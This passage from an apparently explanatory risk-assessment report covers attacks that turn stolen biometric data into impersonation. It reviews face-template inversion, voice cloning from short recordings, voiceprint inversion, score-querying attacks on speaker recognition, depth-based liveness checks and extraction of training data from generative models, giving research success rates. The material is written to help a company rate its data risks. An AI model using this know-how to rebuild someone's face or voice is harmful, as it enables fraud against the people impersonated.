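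Dai and colleagues found an even wider spread. On LFW, ElasticFace accepted 92% of the faces reconstructed from ArcFace templates, but three smaller or differently built models accepted only 65%, 44% and 28%. On AgeDB, those three accepted 10%, 2% and 1%, although the reconstructed faces were compared with the original photo.

For a company that checks identities, this means a face rebuilt from a recent selfie is most dangerous to the company's own matcher, which holds the template, and less dangerous to a bank that compares the face with a nine-year-old passport photo. This research has left commercial systems largely untested. Han and colleagues show a few rebuilt faces that received high confidence scores from a commercial comparison service, but these examples don't establish a success rate.

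### When the attacker does not know the model

All the high rates above depend on access to the model that computed the templates, and a thief who has only the templates may not know which model that was. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, gave four earlier methods, each trained on ArcFace templates, templates from other models. Success against the original photo fell to about 1% at a false match rate of 1 in 100 and about 0.1% at 1 in 1,000, which is what a stranger's face would achieve.

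The researchers then built a method for this situation. They sorted recognition models into five families by how their templates are spread out, trained on one model from each family, and used software to estimate which family an unfamiliar template most resembles. On six models outside the training set, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 25% to 37% of rebuilt faces on LFW matched the original photo, and 15% to 17% of comparisons with other photos succeeded. The method does worse than specialised methods on familiar templates. For ArcFace, 57% of its comparisons with other photos succeeded, compared with 95% for LBFTI.

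An unknown model therefore gives real but incomplete protection, and only while its identity stays secret. Companies name their suppliers in contracts, privacy notices and press releases, and staff move between firms, so an assessor should give little credit for a model whose identity is merely unadvertised and more for one that outsiders cannot run.

### Whether people recognise the target

Wang and colleagues showed ten participants faces that DiffMI had rebuilt from a model designed to resist inversion. When participants saw a rebuilt face next to the target, they judged the two to be the same person 71.5% of the time. When they had to pick the target from three candidates, each shown in two photos, they were right about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers had chosen the wrong candidates for their resemblance to the target.

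LBFTI's test was larger and easier. In an online questionnaire with 156 valid responses, people picked the correct original from four photos 92% of the time. The three wrong photos were chosen at random, so some would have shown people of a different sex or age, and a rough likeness would have been enough to rule those out.

Both studies asked strangers to compare pictures side by side, much like a clerk checking a document. This is a poor model of how a colleague or sister would judge the face, because they remember it in much more detail and might notice at once that the jaw is wrong. However, a colleague glancing at a small profile picture may not look that carefully. Neither study tested people who knew the target, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that templates encode the general shape of the face poorly, which gives some reason to expect familiar viewers to be harder to convince.

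### Whether a still face is enough

These experiments output a picture. Several of the researchers state that their attacker can insert it directly into the recognition software, which the 2023 Idiap study describes as a simplification because a real attacker might have to hold a printed photograph up to a camera. The reported rates therefore don't apply to a login with working liveness detection.

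A still image is enough for some frauds. A fake social media account needs only a profile photo, and some services accept an uploaded picture without checking that a live person took it. Wang and colleagues name forged identity documents and impersonation in video calls among the threats, but they did not test either. Some researchers can also rebuild a face in three dimensions and choose its angle, but this does not produce a person who talks and moves. For video calls, the evidence is that a template can give an impersonator a usable reference picture, but it includes no measurement of how often people on a call would believe the result.

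### The invented company's templates

If the company stores its 200,000 face templates without template protection, it should rate them as recognisable pictures of its customers unless it can show that outsiders have no access to the recognition model. A US court's finding that one company's face signatures cannot be reversed does not justify a lower rating.

If anybody can download the model, an assessor should expect most of the templates to yield a face that the company's own matcher would accept if there were no liveness check. Strangers would match most of those faces to the right customer. If the model is private and stays private, the figures for unknown models are the better guide. Applied to 200,000 templates, they suggest that about 49,000 to 73,000 rebuilt faces would match the original selfie at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The estimate is rough because the test pictures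 came from the internet, not from an identity check. The thief would also struggle to tell which reconstructions were good.

Rebuilding faces from templates matters when a thief takes only the matching database, which is plausible because the database is small. The thief would then also need the list that links customer numbers to names, or would have to recognise people by comparing the rebuilt faces with photos online. A thief who copies the whole store gets the selfie videos, which are better than any reconstruction, so the templates add almost nothing.

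Deleting the selfies earlier would considerably reduce the company's risk, but the templates would then be the most revealing record of a face that it still holds. The company should find out now which model computed the templates, who can run that model, and whether any of its services return exact similarity scores.

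## Judging what a voice recording or voiceprint gives away

A thief can use a stolen voice recording as it is, but has to turn a voiceprint back into speech first. The evidence on recordings is also much better. Several experiments have played clones made from recordings to hundreds of people. Few have tried to rebuild voices from voiceprints, and their success rates mostly measure how often software accepted the result.

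### How a cloning model uses a recording

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about noise that people can add to recordings to hinder cloning, explains that a cloning model combines two inputs, the text to be spoken and a short reference clip of the voice. The model first reduces the clip to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers much like a voiceprint. From the text and the embedding, it predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the speech is at each pitch from moment to moment. Another program then turns the spectrogram into sound.

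The words in the reference clip therefore hardly matter. A customer who once read out a row of digits for an identity check has supplied enough audio for a model to generate any speech in their voice. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) points out that deleting someone's recordings from the training data doesn't prevent cloning, because these models can copy voices they weren't trained on.

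Voice conversion, the kind of cloning that starts from another person's speech instead of text, also works live. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, report that such systems can run with a delay of under a tenth of a second, fast enough for a phone call. They say this technique was used in a 2024 fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about HK$200 million in 15 payments, on the orders of people posing as senior executives in a video call. Converted speech keeps traces of the person who really spoke, and the researchers' software identified that person with up to 91% accuracy. This could help investigators who already have a recording of the suspect, but only after the fraud has happened.

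### How much speech is enough

Qwen advertises voice cloning from three seconds of audio. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but independent experiments have made convincing clones from not much more. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each. The clips in their study averaged about five seconds, and the commercial service they used offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Tang and Groh made each clone from a single recording, with an average length of 11.6 seconds.

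Other researchers used much longer recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave the same service about four minutes of read sentences per speaker. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, collected at least an hour for each of four newsreaders, and mention a provider's suggested minimum of 30 minutes. They used the hour to train a model on that speaker's voice, which ought to give a closer copy than a single reference clip. It is hard to say how much closer, because the studies had different speakers and asked their listeners different questions. The short clips matter more to an assessor, because a company with ten seconds of clear speech per customer already holds enough for somebody to clone those customers' voices.

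### Whether listeners notice

Barrington and colleagues asked 304 people whether two clips came from the same person, without telling them that some of the voices were AI-generated. The median listener said yes every time for two real clips of one person, 83% of the time when one of the clips was a clone of that person's voice, and 11% of the time for real clips of two people with similar voices.

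Tang and Groh's listeners were less likely than those in the other study to hear two clips as the same speaker, whether the second clip was cloned or real, probably because Tang and Groh's real recordings came from different occasions. In both studies, listeners accepted a clone about 85% as often as a second real clip. Some clones were much more convincing than others. Of Tang and Groh's 400 pairs of a real voice and its clone, most listeners heard one speaker in 58% and two speakers in 26%, and they split evenly on the rest.

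Fakes are harder to spot without a real clip for comparison, as when a bank clerk takes a call from a stranger. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

Lavan and colleagues found even less difference. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and a clone of each, and labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 new listeners and added 40 invented AI voices, the figures were 70% for clones, 72% for real voices and only 39% for invented voices. Using a recording of a real person therefore seems to make a fake voice sound more human, as well as like that person. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips,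 which may have made the real people sound less natural.

These results are among the worse ones in the literature. In many of the 12 earlier studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, listeners were 60% to 80% accurate. Several of the 12 used fakes from collections published between 2017 and 2021, and the choice of cloning method alone could change accuracy by up to 20%. In a newer experiment, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people judged 20 utterances each, and they too did best on authentic speech and worst on fully synthetic speech.

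Knowing the speaker may not help people detect a voice clone. In the one relevant experiment in Gohsen and colleagues' review, Barnekow and colleagues cloned a professor whose voice the participants knew, and the participants identified the clone correctly in only 37% of cases. One experiment with one professor can't settle the question, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a customer's family would notice a clone.

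Hearing a voice tell a scam story may not help listeners judge whether it is AI either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people, half with AI voices and half with human actors reading the same scripts. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also had. The study was small and used stock AI voices rather than copies of real people's, so it tested whether listeners could tell AI voices from human ones, not whether they could recognise a relative.

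Mild distraction seems to do little harm to listeners' accuracy. In Gohsen and colleagues' own experiment with 30 people, a light memory task did not generally reduce accuracy, and watching related news footage while listening improved it. None of these experiments reproduced a frightening phone call, which is a much heavier distraction.

### What makes one recording worth more than another

**Length** matters most in very short recordings. Going from one second to ten can turn a poor clone into a usable one, but going from thirty seconds to a minute probably matters little for instant cloning. Long archives also help an impersonator by capturing more variation in a voice. Listeners in Tang and Groh's study often failed to recognise a real person across two occasions, so a single clip evidently captures only one of the ways somebody sounds. Years of customer-service calls would include the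 same caller relaxed, hurried and angry.

Clean recordings take less work to prepare. To get their hour of audio per newsreader, Gohsen and colleagues searched video sites, cut out noisy and duplicate passages by hand, and used software to remove music and background noise. A company that asks its customers to speak clearly in a quiet room has already done most of this work. Background noise from a crowded shop doesn't make a recording safe, though, since the same software would work on it.

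Barrington and colleagues found that listeners said "same person" more often, and were worse at telling real voices from clones, when the clips were of sentences read aloud rather than unscripted answers. Cloned reading is therefore more convincing than cloned conversation, so a customer's scripted recording is a natural source for a fake voicemail or recorded statement. Someone planning a long conversation with the customer's brother would learn more from an ordinary phone call, which contains the customer's own phrases and habits.

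With voices, as with faces, a verified name may matter more than the length or quality of the recording. Ten seconds from an identity check can be more useful to an impersonator than an hour of excellent speech from an unknown person. Call-centre recordings are nearly as useful, because most callers give their name and account number in the first minute.

### Rebuilding a voice from a voiceprint

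Cloning models describe a speaker with a list of numbers, and a thief could try supplying a stolen voiceprint in its place. Face generators that accept templates work almost like this, but ready-made voice models have done badly. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three published models that accept such lists, including a 2021 model built specifically to rebuild voices, by giving them voiceprints of celebrities. The recognition model that had computed the voiceprints scored the resulting speech as more like a stranger's than like the original speaker's. All three models are at least four years old, and later ones might do better.

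Researchers have succeeded by training a model for the purpose. In *V2S attack* (2019), Nakamura, Saito and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a speaker-recognition model but no recordings of the target. They trained a voice converter to produce speech that the recognition model would accept as the target's. It performed about as well as ordinary converters trained on a very small amount of the target's speech, a modest standard even in 2019.

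Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher (2024) give the clearest figures in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*. They assumed a thief had copied a set of unencrypted voiceprints, and they converted other people's utterances to match each one. When the voiceprints came from a model the attacker could use, that model accepted 99.7% of the converted utterances at a false match rate of 1 in 100.

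The researchers then tested an attacker who knew the model's general design but could not run it, and had to train a substitute on different speakers. As with face models, the two models give different numbers to the same person but arrange voices in a similar pattern, like two maps of one town with one map rotated. The researchers estimated the rotation by comparing the whole stolen set with a set of their own, without knowing who any of the speakers were. The original model then accepted 91% of the rebuilt voices at 1 in 100, compared with 6% without the rotation.

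Several features of the experiment flatter the attack:

- The recognition model was a small one, with 1.4 million adjustable values where the full version has 22 million.
- The attacker's substitute had the same design and learned from the other half of the same collection of celebrity interviews.
- A rate of 1 in 100 is a hundred times looser than NIST's guidelines allow, and the researchers give no voice result at a stricter one.
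- The rebuilt voices were less distinct from one another than they should have been. When software tried to tell the targets apart from the rebuilt speech alone, its error rate was 13%, compared with 0.17% when the attacker had the model.

The last point matters for impersonation because speech can score high enough to pass as the target and still sound like a blend of several people. In the same paper, the technique did far worse on handwritten digits, where success fell from 55% at a loose threshold to under 1% at a threshold of 1 in 100. The voice result may be just as fragile at a threshold that a careful bank would choose, but these figures don't show whether it is.

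A voiceprint doesn't contain the customer's words, so a leak of voiceprints doesn't reveal the contents of calls. It also seems to hold little about how the customer talks. Gerstner tested whether a standard speaker-recognition model could identify the person speaking through a converted voice. The model's embeddings mostly reflected how the voice sounded, not the speaker's mannerisms, and she had to retrain it for the task. Speech rebuilt from a voiceprint would have to take its rhythm and phrasing from somebody else, and a close friend might notice.

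### Impersonation from scores alone

Hwang and colleagues studied an attacker who has neither a recording nor a voiceprint of the target. The attacker can submit speech to a speaker-recognition system under the target's name and see the similarity score, but knows nothing about the model's internals.

Exact scores can let an attacker work out the enrolled template. Suppose that template is (0.6, 0.8), using the two-number templates from earlier. A voice with template (1, 0) scores 0.6 against it and a voice with template (0, 1) scores 0.8, which gives the attacker both numbers. Real voiceprints have hundreds of numbers, and the attacker doesn't know exactly what template the target's system would compute for a submitted voice, so a limited set of scores gives only an estimate. The researchers could turn such an estimate into a voice because they had trained a model to generate speech from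 voiceprints.

Researchers tested five openly available recognition models, mostly on English speech from celebrity interviews. The quicker version of the attack used 50 queries per target to produce a single clip. The systems accepted 62% to 92% of these clips at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, and 17% to 60% at a stricter threshold. Two systems for Chinese speech accepted 71% and 88% at the looser threshold, but only 4% and 17% at the stricter one.

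In the slower version, the attacker adjusted the voice in response to each score and succeeded against all 100 targets on every English system. This took an average of about 300 queries at the looser threshold, or five minutes at one query a second, and 800 at the stricter one. Searching directly for a suitable sound, without the trained model, took about 6,300 and 13,600 queries respectively.

Like the score-based attack on faces, this one needs a system that returns scores and allows many attempts. A company may not know whether its system does. Hwang and colleagues point out that cloud services often return scores so that their business customers can set their own thresholds, and that a score can pass between systems even when the caller sees only "accepted". They asked for permission to test commercial services, but the providers did not grant it, so they tested none. They expect the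 results to carry over because commercial systems probably use similar models, but that is a guess. They also left out liveness detection.

### Where the voice evidence is thinner than the face evidence

Judging by the headline figures, voiceprints look at least as easy to invert as face templates. The table shows the most comparable results, using rebuilt faces from the LFW collection.

| What the attacker has | Faces | Voices |
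|---|---|---|
| Template, and use of the model that made it | Up to 99.9% accepted at 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% accepted at 1 in 100 |
| Template, but no use of the model | 25% to 37% accepted at 1 in 1,000 | 91% accepted at 1 in 100, with the model's design known |
| Similarity scores only | About 40,000 queries per face | About 300 to 800 queries per voice on average |

The face and voice figures are less comparable than they look. The voice figures allow at least ten times as many false matches. In the second row, the face researchers attacked models from outside their training set without being told the design, which is a much harder task. The third row exaggerates the contrast because the 50-query voice attack adapts a face attack that an overlapping group published in 2024, so a face attack can need far fewer than 40,000 queries.

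The bigger difference is how thoroughly each figure has been tested. Face researchers have checked rebuilt faces against other photos of the same person, against several other companies' models, and against people. They found large weaknesses, such as faces that match the original photo but not one taken years later. Thebaud and colleagues compared each rebuilt voice only with the voiceprint it came from, so a high match rate doesn't show that the voice would match a recording of the customer with a cold or on a bad line. Such figures can also change a lot under harder tests. Thebaud and colleagues cite a 95% success rate for the 2018 face method by Mai and colleagues, but the rate was 40% when the Idiap researchers later tried that method on a stronger model at a stricter threshold.

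The success rates in both voice studies measure how often software accepted the result, not how often a listener believed it. Thousands of human judgments exist for clones made from recordings, so an assessor can say roughly how often one convinces a stranger. No such figure exists for speech rebuilt from a voiceprint. Hwang and colleagues say that score-based impersonation has been studied less for voices than for faces, fingerprints or finger veins.

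An assessor also cannot tell how much a voiceprint gives away from how well it performs at recognition. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026) tried to rebuild sound from several kinds of audio embedding and concluded that an embedding's usefulness does not show how much of the original audio someone could recover. It tested music, and left other kinds of audio and direct measures of privacy loss to later work.

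### The invented company's voice data

The company should rate the 30-second recordings of all 200,000 customers as ready to clone. Each recording is about ten times as long as Qwen says its model needs, and longer than the clips used to make most of Tang and Groh's clones. The customers were speaking clearly to a service that checks their words, and each customer number can be matched to a verified name in the same backups. If a thief cloned one of these voices, a stranger comparing the clone with the real customer would more often than not think they were the same person.

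Shortening the recordings wouldn't change the rating, because ten seconds is also enough to imitate a voice. The company can lower the risk only by deleting the recordings or not collecting them. The transcription supplier's copies deserve the same rating as the company's own, as does the selfie video if it has sound.

The inventory lists no voiceprints, but the company should ask its transcription supplier whether it computes any. The company would also hold some if it started recognising returning callers by voice. If 200,000 voiceprints leaked and nothing else did, they would deserve a lower rating than the recordings, but not a low one. If outsiders can run the recognition model, the company should assume that a thief could produce speech the company's system would accept for most customers, at least at a loose threshold. Keeping the model private would help less than the company might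 hope, because 91% of rebuilt voices passed in the one experiment where the attacker knew only the model's design. That attack relied on a large set of voiceprints, so a leak of two or three would be much less serious.

On present evidence, voiceprints would be much less useful than recordings for fooling people. A thief could produce only a voice of uncertain likeness, with someone else's way of talking. No study shows how often that would fool a colleague or a parent, so the company shouldn't assume it never would. If the company ever offers voice comparison to its business customers, it should check whether that service gives out exact scores, as it does for faces.

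## Judging what depth data adds

A depth scan is hard to use for impersonation on its own. It could still matter because it records the true shape of a face, which might improve a moving digital double, and because some face checks use depth to tell a person from a flat picture.

### How devices measure depth

The front camera of an iPhone with Face ID uses structured light, meaning that it projects a known pattern and looks at how the pattern lands. Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, told Popular Science for a 2017 article that the technique goes back decades. The projector and the camera sit slightly apart, so the place where a dot appears in the camera's image depends on how far away the surface is. In the simplest arrangement:

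distance = f × b / s

Here b is the gap between projector and camera, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, and s is how far the dot has shifted in the image. For a hypothetical camera with f = 600 pixels and b = 25 mm, a dot on the tip of a nose 300 mm away shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot on a cheek 20 mm further back shifts by about 47.

Some iPhones also have a LiDAR scanner on the back, which times how long light takes to bounce back. A surface 1 mm further away delays the light by about seven trillionths of a second, so fine detail is hard to capture. *Double-Helix Active Geometry* (Wen, 2026) describes phone LiDAR as giving true distances, but only at short range and at scattered points.

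Apple's Vision Pro measures the user's face in 3D to build the Persona described earlier, but once a headset is on, its cameras see the face only from very close. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (2024) uses such close-up views to animate an existing avatar. Recordings from a worn headset therefore mostly capture expressions, and a thief who wanted the likeness would look for the finished avatar or the scan behind it.

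### Depth maps, meshes and unlock templates

A raw depth map is a grid of distances. *High-Fidelity 3D Digital Human Head Creation from RGB-D Selfies* (2020) used an iPhone X, which recorded a grid of 640 by 480, or 307,200 distances, in every frame. Users turned their heads for less than ten seconds and produced 200 to 300 frames, each with a matching colour image. The phone projects only thousands of dots, so software must estimate most of the distances from neighbouring ones. Some of the distances are to the wall behind the user.

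The face mesh that apps can request is much coarser. According to Apple's *ARFaceGeometry*, the phone adjusts a general face model to the user's dimensions, shape and current expression. Everybody's mesh has the same points joined in the same way, and only the positions differ. *Real-Time, Objective Assessment of Facial Paralysis Using a Mobile Tool (FaceADE)*, which describes a medical app built on this mesh, puts the number of points at 1,220. A mesh can show how wide someone's nose is, but it will probably miss a small scar. Similarly, according to *3D Face From X* (2018), simple face models in general capture the basic shape but usually lose wrinkles.

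The Face ID template combines captures from several poses into a list of numbers used to compare faces, rather than a set of measurements. The inversion experiments described earlier used templates of ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether anyone could rebuild a face from a Face ID template. That question matters little for the data a company stores, because Apple keeps Face ID templates on the phone.

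### Avatars with and without depth

A few years ago depth was a clear advantage for anyone building a digital double with a phone. In 2018, *3D Face From X* argued that methods using colour video alone struggled to follow a face accurately in real time and could fail in the dark, while depth cameras handled both. The 2020 iPhone X system fitted its head model to the depth and colour frames together. Depth supplied only part of the result, because the system generated the skin's colour and fine surface detail at high resolution whatever the quality of the input.

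*A Local Appearance Model for Volumetric Capture of Diverse Hairstyle* (2023) also built personal avatars from iPhone scans. It used depth and colour together to track the phone's position, and a model trained on better recordings filled the gaps. The paper reports that the depth scans were noisy.

Newer systems can work without depth data. *FiCA* (Youwang, Yang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) turns one casual portrait into a photorealistic head within five seconds and can then animate it in real time. *Learning Semantic Inpainting for Animatable Gaussian Head Avatars* (2026) also starts from a single image. With only one photo, the software has to invent whatever the photo doesn't show, such as the back of the head. According to *UIKA* (2026), earlier single-portrait methods also often get worse when the viewer moves far from the original angle. *UIKA* addresses this by accepting any number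 of ordinary photos.

A depth scan made while somebody turns their head would cover the missing angles, but a selfie video of the same movement would cover them too and also record colour. In *HRM^2Avatar* (2025), which builds whole-body avatars from scans with a single phone, leaving out the close-up shots badly damaged the fine texture, and leaving out the footage of movement distorted the clothing. Varied pictures therefore look more valuable than depth measurements for a fake that people watch on a screen.

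A direct way to test what depth data adds would be to build two avatars of one person, one with depth data and one without, and ask people who know that person which is more convincing. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### How much more accurate a measured shape is

Surgeons and orthodontists need to measure faces, so they have compared the shapes directly. *Evaluating smartphone-based 3D imaging techniques for clinical application* (Hartmann, Weiherer and colleagues, 2025) scanned 30 volunteers with an iPhone 14 Pro in two ways and used a five-unit clinical camera system as the reference. The researchers marked 15 points on each face and measured how far each point in the phone's models was from the same point in the reference.

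| Measure | Shape from photographs | Shape from the front depth camera |
|---|---|---|
| Average error at the marked points | 0.8 mm | 1.1 mm |
| Error at the left side of the nose | 0.64 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Average difference in volume, by region of the face | 1.8 cubic cm | 3.1 cubic cm |

So the photographs gave the better shape, though by only 0.3 mm on average. Hartmann and colleagues used the phone's LiDAR to set the scale of the photographic models, then rescaled the models from both methods to fit the reference before comparing them. Their figures therefore measure errors in the shape of the face but are of little use for judging errors in its overall size, where a depth sensor ought to help most. They also review other tests of the front depth camera, in which the differences ranged from 0.86 mm overall to more than 3 mm.

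Singh, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of single camera photogrammetry and LIDAR-based facial scanning*, found a small advantage for depth. They measured 36 orthodontic patients with calipers, an iPhone app that uses LiDAR, and a 3D model built from ordinary video. The video model's worst average error was 5.4 mm, along the left side of the jaw, while the LiDAR app's worst was about 2 mm. The difference between the two phone methods was statistically significant only for mouth width. The significance test could easily have missed an error of a few millimetres, because jaw length varied by more than a centimetre between patients. The app also built its models from photographs, so the advantage may not be due to LiDAR alone.

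Both studies used careful captures, made by an operator moving around a person who sat still. Neither tested a face shape estimated from one selfie. An impersonator would often have to rely on such an estimate, and it could be much less accurate.

Size is the one thing an ordinary photo can't supply, because a small face close to the camera can look the same as a larger face further away. Wen used LiDAR distances to set the scale of scenes photographed from two positions. A learned model with 1.26 billion parameters was more accurate than his method, but only after he gave it the correct scale. He tested general scenes, not faces. The missing scale hardly matters on a video call, because viewers can't tell whether a head is 2% too large.

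### Three-dimensional faces rebuilt from templates

An attacker may not need a depth scan to get a 3D face. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) reconstructed one from an ordinary face template. They assumed that the attacker had a copy of the template database and either white-box access to the recognition model or black-box access plus full knowledge of another model. As in their 2D method, they used a pretrained face generator, but this one can render the same synthetic face from any angle.

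The rebuilt shape is an estimate, because a template computed from a flat photo contains no measured depth. The researchers tested only flat pictures of their 3D faces. They mention masks as a possible use but made none.

The 3D face helped because the attacker could choose the angle whose template was closest to the stolen one. For an attacker with full knowledge of ArcFace, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, choosing the angle raised success from 80% to 84% on LFW and from 83% to 89% on MOBIO. The largest gain was 17 percentage points, from 48% to 65%, for an attacker with black-box access to ArcFace.

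Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's later 2D method did about as well as their 3D method. On ArcFace templates, they report success rates of 85% for the 2D method and 83% for the 3D method on LFW, 85% for both on MOBIO, and 60% and 53% on AgeDB. The 3D method did better against some other recognition models, by up to 9 points. An attacker has little reason to reconstruct the shape of a face when the recognition software works from flat pictures.

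They also displayed their flat reconstructions on a tablet in front of three phones' cameras, instead of feeding in the files directly. ArcFace accepted 85% to 87% of them on MOBIO, about the same as with direct input. The test system had no liveness detection, however, and a depth sensor would detect that the tablet is flat.

### Depth as a sign of a live person

Depth data helps distinguish a face from a picture of one because a picture is flat. As a simplified example, suppose a sensor measures the distances to a person's forehead, nose and chin as 350, 325 and 350 mm. A straight line from forehead to chin would be 350 mm away at the nose, so the nose sticks out by 25 mm. For a tablet showing a face and tilted away from the camera, the three distances might be 340, 345 and 350 mm. The middle one is exactly on the line, so the surface is flat. Real systems examine the whole depth map, but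 a picture fails their checks for the same reason.

Apple uses depth more strictly, because Face ID also compares the shape of the face with the enrolled user's. The phone digitally signs its captures, randomizes the order of infrared images and depth maps, and projects a pattern specific to that device. It would therefore not accept a stolen file of old depth data as a new capture. A thief would need a physical copy of the face, and Apple trains a separate neural network to detect such fakes.

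How much a leaked scan is worth against a face check depends on what the check does with depth:

- If the check uses only a colour camera, the scan is irrelevant.
- A check that asks only whether the surface is flat gets no information about whose face it is, so an accurate scan has no advantage over a rough guess at the shape.
- If the check compares shape with an enrolled user, accuracy could matter, and a measured scan might be better than a shape inferred from photos.

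The concern about depth data rests on the last of these. It is reasonable, but nobody has quantified the risk. Apple gives no figure for how closely a shape has to match, and the clinical studies suggest that careful photographs come within about a millimetre of a depth scan. The scan's main advantages would be correct size and convenience.

Nobody is publicly known to have impersonated a consumer with stolen depth data, and no published experiment appears to have started from depth data taken from a consumer service. The avatar studies scanned people for research, and the Idiap researchers started from face templates of photographs. An assessor therefore has no success rate to apply to a leak of depth scans, as they would for face templates or voice recordings, and has to judge the risk by reasoning.

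### The invented company's depth scans

The company should rate the depth scans as the least useful data it holds for impersonating a customer. It also has a selfie video of every customer with a scan, which shows the same face in colour and in motion. Current avatar systems need only one picture, so a thief who has the video gains very little from the scan. The company also accepts customers whose phones have no depth sensor, so its sign-up check can't depend on depth.

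This rating holds only if the files contain only depth data. Research captures usually store a colour image with every depth map, and the company's app may have done the same. Somebody has to open a sample of the files to check, but file size is a useful first clue. At two bytes per distance, an uncompressed 640 by 480 depth map takes about 0.6 megabytes, while a mesh of 1,220 points at four bytes per coordinate takes about 15 kilobytes. Any file with colour or infrared pictures should get the same rating as the selfie video.

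Even with a low rating, the company should delete the scans, including backup copies, because nobody there can name a use for them. An adult's face also changes shape slowly, so a scan copied this year could still be accurate if banks later begin to compare face shape at login. If the company finds it needs depth data to check for a live person at sign-up, it can make the check, record the result and discard the scan the same day.

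## Checking whether people can be recovered from a trained model

A company can delete every selfie and recording it holds and still have a model trained on them. The model's usefulness to an impersonator depends on what someone can extract from it, and people can mean different things when they say a model "has" someone's voice.

### Learning, imitating and reproducing

A model has learned from a person if that person's data helped set its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It can imitate a person if it copies their face or voice from a sample that a user supplies. A person is stored in the model only if it can reproduce them, meaning that it generates their likeness without a sample, for instance from a name or a caption.

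Suppose a simple voice program learned from three speakers whose average pitches were 110, 130 and 210 hertz, and kept only the range, 110 to 210. Given a clip of a speaker it wasn't trained on, at 150 hertz, it can imitate the pitch. Nobody could work out from the range that one of the original speakers was at 130, but the range does reveal that somebody spoke at 210, because that speaker was unusual enough to set the upper limit.

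Some speech models are designed to store the voices of people in their training data. *Deep Voice 2* (Arik, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) describes a single system that learned hundreds of voices from less than half an hour of speech each. It stored a set of numbers for each training speaker, and users chose which speaker's voice to generate. Anyone with a copy of such a model can produce those voices without a recording. Most current cloning models instead need a clip of the voice to be copied.

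### Testing whether someone's data was used

A model usually fits the examples it learned from slightly better than new ones. A membership test measures that difference to guess whether a given picture or recording was in the training set. For one picture and a large model, the difference is usually too small to be useful.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (*CDI*, 2025) found that existing tests could not reliably tell whether a large image generator had been trained on a particular image. They then combined the evidence from many images belonging to one owner. With as few as 70 images, their method could tell with more than 99% confidence whether the generator had been trained on the collection.

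Testing many images gives much stronger evidence of whether a model was trained on them than testing one. In a simplified example, a test flags two thirds of training images but also half of all other images, so one flag means little. Over 70 images, it would flag about 47 if the model was trained on them and about 35 if it was not. A collection the model was not trained on would get 47 or more flags less than once in 100 tries.

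An audiobook narrator with hundreds of recordings might be able to prove that a company used them, while a bank customer with one selfie probably couldn't. The method needs more access to the model than a public app gives, and the researchers tested it on image generators, not speech models.

A test can also check whether a model was trained on any data from a person, rather than on a particular file. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) did this with an older type of face generator in *This Person (Probably) Exists*. They could recognise people from its training set even using photos that it hadn't been trained on, and people with many pictures in the set were the easiest to recognise. A positive result doesn't mean that anyone could get a usable likeness out of the model.

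### Reproducing faces and voices without a sample

The best-known evidence that models can reproduce their training data is for images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who could use an image generator and knew the captions of pictures in its training set. They took the 350,000 pictures repeated most often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public generator, and generated 500 images from each caption. By their strict measure, the generator produced near-copies of 94 of the pictures, or about 1 in 3,700.

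More than half of the copied pictures were photographs of a recognisable person. Most had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, so the risk falls mainly on people whose photo appears in many places on the web. However, the researchers also recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in the training set of Imagen, a Google image generator, although each had appeared there only once. The same approach recovered none from Stable Diffusion.

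These figures are a minimum, since a better search might find more. They also count only copies of particular photographs, and an impersonator doesn't need the exact photograph. Image generators can also reproduce the likenesses of many celebrities from their names alone, in scenes that were never photographed. The evidence gives much less reason to expect this for someone who appears in one unnamed picture among millions.

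There are fewer published measurements for sound, and most don't concern voices. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, gave Google's music generator the openings of training tracks and checked whether its continuations copied the originals. They found exact copies in a tiny fraction of cases and approximate matches in about 1%. In 2024 the major record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio, alleging that the services had produced vocals recognisable as singers such as Michael Jackson and Bruce Springsteen. If so, the models had reproduced very famous voices, which must have appeared many times in the training data.

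No published study seems to have measured how often a modern voice-cloning model produces a training speaker's voice when nobody supplies a clip. An assessor therefore has no rate to apply to an ordinary customer, but can't assume it is zero.

### Making a speech model forget someone

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. The strictest way is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Retraining removes whatever the model had stored about a person, but it doesn't stop the model from imitating them.

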